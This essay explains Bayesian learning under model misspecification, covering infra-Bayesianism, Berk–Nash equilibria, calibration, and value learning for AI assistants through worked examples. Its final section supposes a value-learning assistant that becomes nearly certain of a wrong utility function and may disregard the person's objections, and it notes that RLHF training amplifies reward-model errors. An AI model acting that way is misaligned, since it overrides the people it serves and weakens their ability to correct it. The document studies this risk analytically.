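# Infra-Bayesianism and generalized Bayesian updating when no hypothesis is true

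## What does it mean to learn when no hypothesis is true?

A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses about how the data arise, gives each one a weight, and adjusts the weights as data come in. The best-known guarantees of Bayesian inference hold when one of the hypotheses is true. Infra-Bayesianism and generalized Bayesian updating are two families of methods for when none is. Infra-Bayesianism grew out of research on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what people want. Generalized updating comes from statistics, where analysts routinely fit models they know to be simplifications. Learning without a true hypothesis also matters for value learning, in which a machine infers what a person wants from choices, corrections or statements, because nobody can be sure that a set of hypotheses about human values includes the right one.

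### Bayes' rule and its blind spot

Take a commuter who wants to know how often her bus runs late. She considers three hypotheses: the bus is late on 10, 30 or 50 percent of mornings, each morning independently of the rest. Her starting weights are her prior. The likelihood of an observation under a hypothesis is the probability that the hypothesis assigns to it. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the results so that they sum to one, which gives the posterior:

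P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

Here h is a hypothesis, e is the evidence, and P(e) is the sum of the products over all hypotheses. One late bus changes her weights as follows.

| Late rate | Prior | Likelihood of a late bus | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.208 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.375 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.417 |

If the bus were on time the next morning, the 30 percent hypothesis would have the most weight, 0.40. But a rate of 25 percent started with zero weight, and Bayes' rule only multiplies weights, so no run of mornings can give it any. The hypotheses with nonzero prior weight make up the support of the prior, and no update can move weight outside it.

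A learning problem is realizable when the true process is one of the learner's hypotheses and has some weight in the prior. Otherwise the problem is non-realizable and the model is misspecified. Game theorists say that a prior that gives weight to the true process has a "grain of truth". Jewson (2026) notes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that the influence of the prior fades as data accumulate in ordinary models with finitely many parameters, but more data generally do not correct a misspecified model.

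To say how wrong a hypothesis is, statisticians need a score. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what then happened. On the late morning above, in natural logarithms, the three hypotheses have log losses of 2.30, 1.20 and 0.69, and a hypothesis that had ruled out a late bus altogether would have an infinite one. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) of a hypothesis q from the true process p is the extra log loss that someone should expect, per observation, from forecasting with q when p is the truth:

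KL(p, q) = sum over outcomes x of p(x) × log( p(x) / q(x) )

A hypothesis's KL divergence from the truth is zero only when the two agree. The hypothesis with the smallest divergence is the best-fitting one, which statisticians also call pseudo-true.

Log loss scores forecasts, but a learner that acts needs a different measure. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action based on everything observed so far. Regret is how much less reward a learner gets than a stated benchmark policy would get, such as the policy of a commuter who knew the bus line perfectly from the first day.

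### Three ways for a prior to be bad

People complain of a "bad prior" in situations that have little in common, and the bus is enough to tell them apart.

Suppose the true rate is 30 percent, but the commuter starts with 0.999 of her weight on 10 percent and 0.001 on 30 percent. The KL divergence between the two hypotheses is about 0.15 per morning, so on average the evidence will make their weights equal after about 45 mornings. After that, the true hypothesis will on average have more weight. This problem is realizable because her class contains the true rate, and its small starting weight only delays her learning.

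Now suppose the true rate is 25 percent. The truth is outside her class, but the 30 percent hypothesis approximates it well, with a KL divergence of 0.006, against 0.09 for the 10 percent hypothesis and 0.13 for the 50 percent one. Her posterior will concentrate on 30 percent, and her forecasts will be nearly as good as if she knew the true rate. The error can still matter, depending on how she uses the forecasts. Suppose a late bus delays her by 20 minutes, and a tram that is never late takes five and a half minutes longer than a punctual bus. At a late rate of 30 percent the tram is the better choice, and at 25 percent the bus is. She will settle on the tram and lose half a minute on average every morning for as long as she commutes. With higher stakes, the same small gap in log loss could lead to a much larger loss, because KL divergence doesn't measure the consequences of acting on a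 forecast.

Finally, suppose the bus is late on 98 percent of mornings. No hypothesis in her class is close to that rate. Her best-fitting hypothesis, 50 percent, has a log loss of 0.69 every morning, while someone who knew the true rate would average 0.10. Yet her posterior will put nearly all its weight on 50 percent. Posterior weights are only relative to the other hypotheses in the class, so a weight near 1 doesn't show that a hypothesis forecasts well. She could catch the mistake by checking her forecasts against the record, but Bayes' rule doesn't include that check. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, describes a harder case, a coin whose runs of heads and tails keep doubling in length. Even a learner who allows for every possible bias never forecasts this coin well.

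### Why the truth is usually missing

Adding hypotheses until one of them is true might work for a bus, but it already mostly fails in applied statistics. Jewson notes that nobody has time to elicit the infinitely many probability statements in a full prior, and that analysts increasingly work with high-dimensional or observational data that are hard to model correctly. Some misspecification is deliberate. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, gives the example of analysts who replace a complicated dependence structure with dependence between pairs only, because the ideal model would take too long to run.

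An agent that acts in the physical world faces a deeper obstacle. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts a video game player, who can in principle hold the whole game in his head, with an agent that is part of the environment it is trying to influence. The second agent is smaller than its environment, and a complete model of that environment would have to include a complete model of the agent, which would be as big as the agent itself. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism with Alex Appel, gave a computational version of this argument in a podcast interview (Filan, 2021). An agent has to work with all its hypotheses at once, so each must require less computation than the agent does, and the agent itself cannot be one of them. She also raised an older paradox, that people who hear a prediction of their own behaviour can do the opposite.

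More computing power does not obviously help. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) studies agents simulated inside a universal computer, using Conway's Game of Life as an example. It proves that such an agent, whatever its size, in effect faces an environment that has infinitely many states and is only partly visible to it. Applying this theorem to the physical world requires assuming that the world resembles the formal model, which is a fairly safe assumption.

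A learner might try to prepare for anything by including every process that a computer could generate. Ray Solomonoff's prior does this by weighting each possible data stream by the chance that a universal computer fed a random program would produce it, but no computer can calculate the resulting forecasts. Hilary Putnam's argument shows that no forecasting method a computer can run will learn to forecast every sequence a computer can produce. For any such method, a computer can produce a sequence of bits by calculating the method's forecast at each step and then writing down whichever bit the method rated less likely. The method never learns to forecast this sequence. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents Solomonoff's approach as an attempt to meet two computability requirements for a universal predictor, and uses a generalization of Putnam's argument to show that the attempt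 fails. Sterkenburg examined the same proposal earlier in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018).

The argument from self-reference is weaker than it first looks, however. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) construct agents whose hypotheses describe whole universes with the agent inside, and whose prior does have a grain of truth. They rely on reflective oracles, idealized devices that answer questions about machines equipped with the same device and randomize wherever a definite answer would produce a contradiction. This lets an agent consistently appear in its own hypothesis class. But as Demski and Garrabrant had pointed out about earlier agents of this type, the construction assumes unlimited processing power. In practice, it is still true that no hypothesis class a real machine could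 use contains everything.

Demski and Garrabrant themselves question whether an agent smaller than the world must lack the true hypothesis. The agent might know the true physics and initial conditions but be able to work out their consequences only very roughly, which leaves it unclear whether its hypothesis class contains the truth. The answer hardly matters for Bayes' rule, because the rule needs a likelihood, and the agent cannot get one from a hypothesis whose predictions it cannot compute.

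A commenter under Gelb's post argued that the difficulty of computing individual hypotheses cannot be what makes learning hard, and that some measure of the whole class must be. Suppose a learner knows that an unknown function on networks of points and links is one of two. One function gives the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to one another, and the other gives the size of the largest group with no links between them. Both are intractable to compute for large networks. But a learner that can choose its own test cases can tell them apart with a single query, using a network of n points with every pair linked. The first function gives n for this network, and the second gives 1.

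Kosoy accepted the example but said it was mostly immaterial. She argued that, outside contrived cases, a class can rarely be learned feasibly if its members are infeasible to evaluate. People need learning algorithms because they know too little to write the answer by hand, so the class has to be very broad. She found it extremely implausible that anyone could, in practice, specify a class this broad that is feasible to learn and contains an exact description of the universe.

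Kosoy's reply is a judgement of plausibility, not a proof, and the commenter is right that hypotheses can be hard to compute without ruling out learning. But in the example, whoever answers the query does the heavy computation. Even after the learner has identified the function, it cannot predict the answer for a large, tangled network. An agent that has to act on its predictions mainly needs that ability, so Kosoy seems to have the stronger argument about the physical world.

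### What would count as a guarantee

In the interview with Filan, Kosoy said that Bayesian agents hold a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", since every hypothesis they entertain takes little computation. When their prior excludes the truth, they give probability one to something false, which causes trouble. Demski and Garrabrant offer a more forgiving reading, in which the hypotheses are a panel of experts and the posterior is the learner's trust in each. The learner's total log loss then stays within a fixed amount of the best expert's, whatever the world is like, and nobody has to believe that any expert is right. Demski and Garrabrant concede that this guarantee covers only predictions. The optimality results they know of for the actions of AIXI, a theoretical agent built on Solomonoff's prior, all assume realizability.

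The two readings conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different guarantees. A guarantee holds for every process in a stated set, against a stated benchmark. Classical theorems about Bayesian learners use the truth as the benchmark and cover only processes in the support of the prior. The expert reading covers every process, but its benchmark is only the best available hypothesis. The choice of benchmark can determine whether a learner is judged successful. If the true late rate is 25 percent and the commuter has settled on the tram, she accumulates no further regret against the policy that her best-fitting hypothesis recommends, but her regret against a commuter who knows the true rate grows every morning.

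*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Appel and Kosoy (writing as Diffractor and Vanessa), presents infra-Bayesianism as a way to solve the problem of misspecified priors. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, so it can specify some features of the world and leave the rest open. The agent assigns no probabilities to what is left open, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, and plans for the worst distribution in the set. It still keeps a prior over hypotheses and learns which of them fit. This weakens the realizability assumption, because the true process no longer has to be a hypothesis, though it must still lie inside one. The guarantee can therefore cover far more processes, but it measures the agent's performance against a lower benchmark, which is what the agent could secure in the worst case.

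Ordinary Bayesian updating shifts weight among hypotheses according to log loss. Generalized Bayesian updating keeps the same hypotheses but lets the analyst choose the loss, such as the number of misclassified cases or a measure that a single outlier cannot dominate. A number called the learning rate sets how strongly the loss counts relative to the prior. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes how weight concentrates on parameters with small loss on the data, while the prior restrains overfitting. No hypothesis needs to be true, or even to be a probability model. The natural benchmark is the hypothesis in the class with the smallest expected loss, so the guarantee is only as useful as the chosen loss.

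## What does ordinary Bayesian updating still guarantee when every hypothesis is false?

Suppose a commuter considers only three hypotheses, that her bus is late 10, 30 or 50 percent of the time. She can treat them as a panel of experts and average their forecasts according to their current weights. Statisticians call this average the Bayesian mixture. Whatever the bus does, the mixture's total log loss can exceed that of any one hypothesis by at most a fixed amount, which depends only on the weight she gave that hypothesis at the start.

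### A bound for every sequence of data

With prior weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, she gives a late bus on the first morning a probability of 0.24. If the bus is late, she updates her weights and gives a second late bus a probability of 0.342. The product, 0.082, is the probability that she has in effect assigned to two late mornings in a row. She would get the same number by averaging over her hypotheses with their original weights: 0.50 × 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.09 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.082. Bayes' rule makes these two calculations agree for a sequence of any length, so the mixture M satisfies

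M(x1, ..., xn) = sum over h of w(h) × P(x1, ..., xn | h)

where w(h) is the prior weight of hypothesis h. No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. Taking negative logarithms gives the bound:

total log loss of the mixture ≤ total log loss of h + ln(1 / w(h))

For the 30 percent hypothesis the last term is 1.20, so the commuter's total log loss will never be more than 1.20 above that of someone who forecast 30 percent every day, even after ten thousand mornings. This bound holds however the data arise. It would hold even if a driver read her forecasts and tried to confound them, although he might make the 30 percent hypothesis forecast badly too. A small prior weight raises the bound fairly little. For a hypothesis that starts with a weight of 0.001, the last term is only 6.9.

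The comparison with the truth is less comfortable. If each morning is independent and the true process p has a fixed late rate, the mixture's expected total excess over a forecaster who knows p is at most

ln(1 / w(h)) + n × KL(p, h)

for every hypothesis h. When h is true the second term is zero. The total excess then stays finite over an endless series of mornings, so the excess per morning has to shrink towards zero. When no hypothesis is true, the second term keeps growing. With a true late rate of 25 percent it grows slowly, and after 250 mornings the limit is about 2.7. With a true rate of 98 percent the limit is about 150, and nearly all of that is real loss, because the commuter has nothing better than the 50 percent hypothesis to fall back on.

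### Where the posterior settles

Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, under fairly general conditions, the posterior concentrates on the best-fitting hypotheses as independent data accumulate. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, sketch the reason for a learner with two hypotheses. Each observation changes the log odds between them, on average, by the difference between the hypotheses' KL divergences from the truth. Any difference in fit, however small, therefore eventually outweighs the prior. If the true late rate is 25 percent, the log odds of the 30 percent hypothesis over the 10 percent one rise by about 0.086 per morning on average, so a hundred typical mornings multiply the odds by about 5,500.

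*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended this result to classes that a finite list of parameters can't describe, such as all sufficiently smooth curves. The theorem requires that the prior put enough weight close to the best-fitting distribution and that the class not be too complex. The more complex the class, the more slowly the posterior concentrates. These conditions can fail in ordinary problems. For example, Bochkina describes simulations by Grünwald and van Ommen in which a regression posterior settled on a blend of hypotheses instead of the best single one.

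Berk's theorem also leaves open which hypothesis the posterior settles on when several tie for the best fit. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, considers a worker who tries to explain her stalled career by her ability and her circumstances. Two explanations fit her record equally well. Either she has no ability, in which case her circumstances make no difference, or she has a particular positive level of ability and her circumstances exactly cancel it. Jin proves that her posterior settles on the first. That explanation needs only one quantity to take an exact value, while the second needs two, so far more explanations close to the first fit almost as well, and their combined weight makes the posterior settle there. Both explanations predict her results in her present job equally well, but only under the second would a change of circumstances alter those results.

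Even when the posterior centres on the right value, its width can be wrong. A 95 percent credible interval contains 95 percent of the posterior weight. If the model is well specified and there is plenty of data, about 95 percent of such intervals would contain the true value across many repetitions of the study. Suppose the commuter now allows every late rate from 0 to 100 percent but still treats mornings as independent, when the bus is actually either late all week or punctual all week. Her 100 mornings then provide only 20 independent observations, one per week. The posterior will centre on roughly the right rate, but her 95 percent intervals will be too narrow by a factor of √5 and will contain the true rate only about 62 percent of the time.

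The general version uses D, the average curvature of the log-likelihood at the best-fitting parameter, and V, the variance of its slope there. The two are equal when the model is right. In large samples the posterior variance is about D⁻¹/n, while the estimate varies across samples with variance D⁻¹VD⁻¹/n, which statisticians call the sandwich covariance. In the bus example V is five times D. Bochkina also reports a proof that, in large samples, an analyst with a misspecified model would do better to replace the posterior with a normal distribution centered on the maximum likelihood estimate, with the sandwich covariance.

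Frazier, Drovandi and Kohn (2023), in *Calibrated Generalized Bayesian Inference*, measured the effect in simulations. They fitted a linear regression, which assumed constant error variance, to data whose error variance rose with two of the predictors. Over 1,000 data sets of 100 observations each, the nominal 95 percent intervals for those two coefficients covered the true values about 87 percent of the time, although the estimates had almost no bias. When the error variance was constant, coverage was close to 95 percent. A larger experiment with 1,000 observations and 20 predictors gave 91 and 87 percent for the same two coefficients. It used only 100 data sets, so those figures could easily be off by a few points, but they don't suggest that ten times as much data fixes the problem.

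### A class that contains nothing good

Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a coin that a Bayesian learner predicts badly even though the log-loss bound holds. The coin gives 1 head, then 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. The learner assumes that the flips are independent with the same unknown bias, and starts with a uniform prior over that bias. Her forecasts therefore follow Laplace's rule of succession, so after k heads in n flips she assigns probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) to heads on the next flip.

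| Run just finished | Flips so far | Heads so far | Forecast of heads | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 2 tails |
| 2 tails | 3 | 1 | 0.400 | 4 heads |
| 4 heads | 7 | 5 | 0.667 | 8 tails |
| 8 tails | 15 | 5 | 0.353 | 16 heads |
| 16 heads | 31 | 21 | 0.667 | 32 tails |
| 32 tails | 63 | 21 | 0.338 | 64 heads |

The forecast swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 and is least accurate at the start of each run. It takes roughly the first third of a run to return to one half. Because the runs keep doubling in length, the time the forecast spends on the wrong side of one half also roughly doubles with each run.

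Her class contains infinitely many biases, and a uniform prior gives no single bias positive weight, so the bound needs a slightly different argument. Under this prior, the mixture assigns probability 1/(n + 1) to each possible number of heads k from 0 to n, and divides it equally among the orders in which k heads can occur. A fixed bias also gives these orders equal probabilities, which sum to at most 1. So no fixed bias can give the observed sequence more than n + 1 times the probability that the mixture gave it. The mixture's total log loss therefore exceeds that of the best fixed bias by at most ln(n + 1), even if someone picks that bias after seeing all the flips.

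After 255 flips, at the end of a run of 128 tails, the learner's total log loss is 164.9. The best fixed bias, one third heads, would have lost 162.3. The difference of 2.6 is well below the guaranteed limit of ln 256, or about 5.5. Someone who forecast 50 percent every time would have lost 176.8, and someone who had noticed the pattern would have lost almost nothing. At flip 170, when heads and tails are level, the learner has lost 2.3 more than the person who always forecast 50 percent. The guarantee holds throughout, but it is of very little use here because no fixed bias forecasts this coin well.

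Gelb contrasts this coin with one that alternates between heads and tails. There Laplace's rule converges to one half, which Gelb counts as a reasonable approximation. Log loss doesn't support that ranking, since over 255 flips of the alternating coin the learner would lose 179.3, more than on the coin with doubling runs. The learner does get the alternating coin's long-run frequency right, which would be enough for someone who only cares about totals but wouldn't help someone predict each flip.

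### Good forecasts, bad decisions

Suppose she must bet on each flip of the alternating coin. She bets on the side she thinks likelier and, when the odds are even, on the side that came up last. After a first head she bets on heads, and tails comes up. The odds are now even, so she bets on tails, and heads comes up. She loses every bet after the first, while a person who always bet on heads would win half. Yet after n flips, her total log loss is still within ln(n + 1) of that of the best fixed bias. So a guarantee about log loss does not guarantee good decisions, even relative to a benchmark from her own class. She could protect herself by tossing another coin to choose her bets, but maximizing expected value does not require this.

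The gap between forecast accuracy and decision quality is wider for rare events. Suppose the true flood risk at a reservoir is 1 in 1,000 each day, but the manager's best-fitting hypothesis puts it at 1 in 100,000. The KL divergence is 0.0036 per day, less than the 0.006 between late rates of 25 and 30 percent, because both flood forecasts give a probability near 1 to no flood, which is the outcome on most days. But suppose a flood costs $1 million and a precaution that prevents the damage costs $100 a day. The manager will skip the precaution because the hypothesis implies an expected loss of only $10 a day. The true expected loss is $1,000 a day, so skipping it costs $900 a day on average.

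Log loss does put some limit on such mistakes. By Pinsker's inequality, a person who chooses the best action under forecast q when p is true loses at most B × √(2 × KL(p, q)) on average, where B is the difference between the best and worst outcomes. For the commuter who takes the tram because she believes the late rate is 30 percent, B is 20 minutes and the limit is 2.2 minutes a day, though she actually loses only half a minute. For the reservoir the limit is about $85,000 a day, which is too large to be reassuring.

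### When actions choose the data

Berk's theorem assumes that the data arrive regardless of what the learner does. An agent that acts partly chooses its own data, so the best-fitting hypothesis can depend on its behaviour, which depends in turn on what it believes. Esponda and Pouzo define a Berk–Nash equilibrium as a strategy and a belief that fit together in two ways. The strategy has to be optimal given the belief, and the belief may give weight only to hypotheses that minimize the KL divergence averaged over the actions that the strategy takes:

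K(s, h) = sum over actions a of s(a) × KL( p(· | a), h(· | a) )

Here s(a) is how often the strategy chooses action a. An action the agent never takes has no weight in the sum, so the agent's beliefs about it can be anything its class allows.

In one of their examples, a monopolist can charge a price of 2 or 10. The true average demand is 34 units at a price of 2 and 2 units at a price of 10. She believes that demand is a straight line, a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The line through both true points has a = 42 and b = 4, which are outside the ranges she considers.

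If the monopolist always charges 2, the only line in her class that matches sales of 34 is 40 − 3 × price. It predicts sales of 10 at the high price, for revenue of 100 instead of 68, so she should switch. If she always charges 10, the lines that match sales of 2 predict sales of at least 26 at the low price, so she should switch back. In the only equilibrium, she charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and believes that demand is 40 − (10/3) × price, which makes the two prices look equally profitable. The high price actually earns 48 less, so she loses about 1.3 per period on average, indefinitely, even though she tries both prices infinitely often. Experimenting could correct a learner's false belief if her class contained the true hypothesis, but it doesn't help this monopolist because no line in her class fits sales at both prices.

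The same paper shows how an agent's behaviour can shape a false belief. An instructor praises or criticizes students after a first performance and then watches a second. The two performances are independent, so her comments have no effect, but she ignores regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. If she praises everyone above average and criticizes everyone else, her best-fitting hypothesis is that criticism raises the next performance by 0.80 standard deviations and praise lowers it by 0.80. She will respond by criticizing more students, which changes the best-fitting hypothesis again. If insincere feedback lowers her payoff by 1.81 for each standard deviation between the performance and the average, she eventually praises only students at least one standard deviation above average and criticizes the other 84 percent. She then believes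 that criticism raises the next performance by 0.29 standard deviations and praise lowers it by 1.53.

Misspecification can also be harmless. A worker who faces a progressive tax and assumes her marginal rate equals her average rate works too hard in equilibrium. Another worker fits a straight line to the same curved tax schedule and, under Esponda and Pouzo's assumptions, chooses the optimal effort. Her line is wrong, but it has the right slope at the income she earns, and her decision depends only on the slope.

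Esponda and Pouzo prove that every game in their finite setting has at least one Berk–Nash equilibrium, and that if behaviour converges, it converges to such an equilibrium. They do not prove that it converges. Equilibrium beliefs also need not match experience. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) points out that a Berk–Nash belief only has to minimize the divergence, even if the minimum is above zero, so agents can keep believing models that their own feedback falsifies. For example, the monopolist expects to sell about 6.7 units at the high price but sells 2.

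Later work asked where such learners actually end up. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, showed that the frequency of an agent's past actions is the key to predicting its behaviour, and described how that frequency evolves with a generalized differential equation. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, studied Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior each period and acts as if it were true. With two actions and two hypotheses that favour different actions, they found three possible outcomes:

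- Each hypothesis fits better than its rival on data from the action it favours. The agent settles on one of them for good, and chance events early on can decide which.
- One hypothesis fits better whichever action the agent takes, and the posterior converges to it.
- Each hypothesis fits worse than its rival on data from the action it favours. The posterior never settles, and the agent keeps switching between the two actions.

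In the third case regret grows in proportion to time, because the agent keeps taking the worse action in a constant share of periods. In the first case it also grows in proportion to time if the agent locks into the hypothesis that favours the worse action. In the second, whether it does depends on whether the better-fitting hypothesis favours the better action. Dai and colleagues apply this to a firm that misjudges how strongly its customers react to price. If the firm underestimates their reaction, a high price can sell less than either hypothesis predicts, which leads the firm to believe demand is low and cut its price. The low price then sells more than either hypothesis predicts, so the firm comes to believe demand is high and raises its price again. A firm that overestimates the reaction can't enter this cycle, but it can lock into the wrong price permanently. Dai and colleagues also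 argue that, with many hypotheses, beliefs should more often settle on one or a few than keep moving among all of them.

The mixture bound still holds for forecasts of what follows the actions the agent takes. It does not limit the agent's errors about actions it no longer takes, and those errors can be the reason it stopped taking them.

### Broader priors, catch-alls and checks

A defender of ordinary Bayesian updating can fairly answer that all these learners started with hypothesis classes that were too narrow. Suppose the person watching the coin had given a thousandth of her prior weight to the hypothesis that the runs keep doubling. Her total log loss would have stayed below 6.9 forever instead of reaching 165 by flip 255. On an ordinary coin, the extra hypothesis would have added only 0.001 to her total loss. Because the added loss is so small, a sensible person should include a great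 many odd hypotheses.

Nonparametric priors, which spread weight over very large classes such as all smooth curves, take this further. Kleijn and van der Vaart give what is probably the best argument for them. Suppose a statistician wants to learn how an outcome depends on some variable, puts a broad prior on the shape of the curve, and wrongly assumes normally distributed errors. Under Kleijn and van der Vaart's conditions, the posterior still converges to the true curve, even though the model is false. So some problems don't require the whole process to be realizable.

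Broader classes of hypotheses take more data to learn, though. If a prior gives a hypothesis that takes k bits to write down a weight of about 2 to the power −k, the mixture can lose up to 0.69 × k more than that hypothesis. For a 1,000-bit description, the limit is 693, which is trivial over a million observations but as much as the commuter would lose by forecasting 50 percent on a thousand mornings. Breadth also has a limit, because Solomonoff's universal prior is uncomputable and Putnam's argument rules out a computable substitute. Someone can always add the hypothesis that would have helped last time, but predicting the next coin may require a different one.

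A catch-all hypothesis that reserves some weight, perhaps 5 percent, for "none of the above" does not avoid this problem. To apply Bayes' rule, the commuter needs the probability of a late bus given that none of the listed hypotheses is true, and "none of the above" does not supply one. If she chooses one half, the catch-all makes the same forecasts as the 50 percent hypothesis and does no better on a bus that is late 98 percent of the time. If she has it follow Laplace's rule, it will forecast that bus well but fail on doubling runs. Whatever she picks, the catch-all forecasts only as well as the specific model she gives it. Without a model, she can't update its weight as evidence comes in or use it to compare the bus with the tram.

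Many working statisticians would say that the commuter should just look at her records. Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi defend this approach in *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics* (2013). They describe an analyst who fits a model by Bayes' rule, simulates new data from it, and compares some feature of the simulations with the real data. If the two differ badly, the analyst looks for a better model. This works quickly on the coin with doubling runs. After 63 flips the longest run is 32 tails. A coin that lands tails two times out of three would produce a run that long about once in 38,000 sets of 63 flips, so anyone who checked would drop the assumption of independent flips.

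This is the strongest of the three repairs, but Gelman and Shalizi acknowledge that it isn't Bayesian updating. They compare it to a scientist testing and rejecting a theory. The analyst has to stop, write a new class of hypotheses and start again with a new prior. The mixture bound then applies from that point, but it doesn't cover earlier losses or limit how many more changes the analyst will need.

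The check also depends on choosing the right feature to compare. An analyst who had compared the number of heads instead of the longest run would have found nothing wrong, since the fitted bias reproduces that number almost exactly. A check also can't find an error that doesn't show up in the data. The reservoir manager would have a 74 percent chance of seeing no flood in 300 days, and a firm that has settled on one price has no recent sales figures for the other.

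An agent could follow a decision rule that makes it more cautious when its model fits badly, but this can create new problems. Jin cites work by Lanzani in which an agent's concern about misspecification depends on what it has observed, and this concern makes the agent cycle between actions. Fudenberg and Mudekereza showed that a penalty on complex models can eliminate those cycles, but the penalty does not follow from Bayes' rule, so someone has to choose it.

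## What happens when the thing missing from the prior is what people value?

A commuter can count late buses, so her records eventually reveal a bad forecast. A machine learning what a person wants never observes that person's values. It observes choices, corrections and statements, which are evidence of values only under some assumption about how values produce them. If the machine's hypotheses leave out something the person cares about, it can predict their choices fairly well while becoming almost certain of the wrong utility function. It may then disregard the person's objections.

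### Learning values by Bayes' rule

The designer of a Bayesian value learner starts with a class of candidate utility functions, each of which assigns a number to every option, and gives each candidate a prior weight. The likelihood comes from a model of how people choose, usually the Boltzmann model:

P(c | u, beta) = exp(beta × u(c)) / sum over options x of exp(beta × u(x))

Here u(c) is the utility of option c, and beta measures how reliably the person picks what she prefers. At beta = 0 she picks at random, and as beta grows she makes fewer mistakes. The learner uses Bayes' rule to compute a posterior over the candidates from her choices, then takes the action with the highest expected utility under that posterior.

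Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, credit the model with covering everything from random to perfect choice with a single number. Their main complaint is that it treats every mistake as noise, when real mistakes follow patterns. People react to an option's framing, weigh losses more heavily than gains, and misjudge very small and very large probabilities.

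The same formula is widely used to train language models. With two options and beta = 1, it becomes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model of this kind to people's comparisons, then train the language model to score well on it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the fitting step is maximum likelihood estimation of a standard economic choice model. Maximum likelihood estimation uses no prior, but with enough data it approaches the same best-fitting hypothesis as a Bayesian posterior would.

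### A hundred deliveries

An assistant watches a person order 100 deliveries. Each time, she chooses between a fast, expensive carrier and a slow, cheap one. The assistant gives equal weight to two hypotheses, "wants speed" and "wants cheapness". Under either hypothesis, the option she wants is worth 1 and the other is worth 0, and beta is 1. In fact, she always picks the carrier that asks for less personal information and doesn't care about speed or price. She picks the cheap carrier 60 times and the fast one 40 times.

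Someone who wanted cheapness would pick the cheap carrier with probability e/(1 + e), or 0.731. Someone who wanted speed would pick it with probability 0.269. The ratio of the two is e, about 2.72, so each cheap choice multiplies the odds for cheapness by e and each fast choice divides them by e. After all 100 choices the odds are

e^(60 − 40) = e^20, or about 485 million to 1.

Both hypotheses are false, but "wants cheapness" has the smaller KL divergence from her behaviour (0.04 per choice, against 0.24), so by Berk's theorem the posterior concentrates on it.

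A predictive check would show that the data fit this hypothesis poorly. If she wanted cheapness, the assistant should have seen about 73 cheap choices, with a standard deviation of 4.4, but it saw 60, about 3 standard deviations too few.

An obvious repair is to fit beta to the data instead of assuming it is 1. Under "wants cheapness" the best value is 0.41, which makes a cheap choice 60 percent likely. Under "wants speed" the best value is 0, if beta can't be negative, which makes every choice a coin toss. The odds become 0.6^60 × 0.4^40 / 0.5^100, or about 7 to 1. (Averaging over a flat prior on beta, instead of taking the best value, would give a little over 40 to 1.) These odds are far less extreme than those with beta fixed at 1, but they would keep growing if more choices came in at the same 60/40 split.

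| Assistant | Odds for cheapness after 100 choices | Cheap choices it expects in 100 | Odds after 1,000 choices at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta fixed at 1 | 485 million to 1 | 73 | e^200 to 1 |
| Beta fitted | 7 to 1 | 60 | 556 million to 1 |

With beta fitted, the assistant needs about ten times as many deliveries to become equally sure of the same false hypothesis, but the odds still grow without limit. Fitting beta also disables the check, because the fitted model predicts 60 cheap choices, exactly as many as occurred. The 40 fast choices, every one of which protected her privacy, now count as slips. A finer check might still work if somebody thinks to make it. Under the Boltzmann model, her slips should become rarer as the price gap widens, and hers would not.

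If the assistant orders for her, it will always use the cheaper carrier, and she will get the more private one 60 percent of the time instead of always. New options can make this worse. A third carrier that undercuts the others by selling its customers' addresses would get every order. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) describes the general pattern for language models, where training favours responses that the fitted preference model overvalues, so it amplifies the model's errors instead of averaging over them.

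### Three faults with different remedies

The assistant failed because her utility function was outside its hypothesis class. Two other faults could have produced the same 60 cheap choices, and the designer could not fix either by adding privacy to the list.

The first is a wrong model of how she chooses. If she wants speed, but the order page preselects the cheap carrier and she often fails to notice, then "wants speed" is true and in the class. The assistant will still converge on cheapness, because it models her as a Boltzmann chooser, who with any positive beta picks what she wants more often than not. To infer her preference correctly, it would need a model of how people respond to preselected options.

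The other possibility is that several utilities fit her behaviour equally well. Suppose the designer lets beta be negative, so that the class includes people who tend to choose what they don't want. The hypotheses "wants cheapness, beta 0.41" and "wants speed, beta −0.41" then assign the same probability to every choice she could make, so more deliveries leave the odds between them at their prior value.

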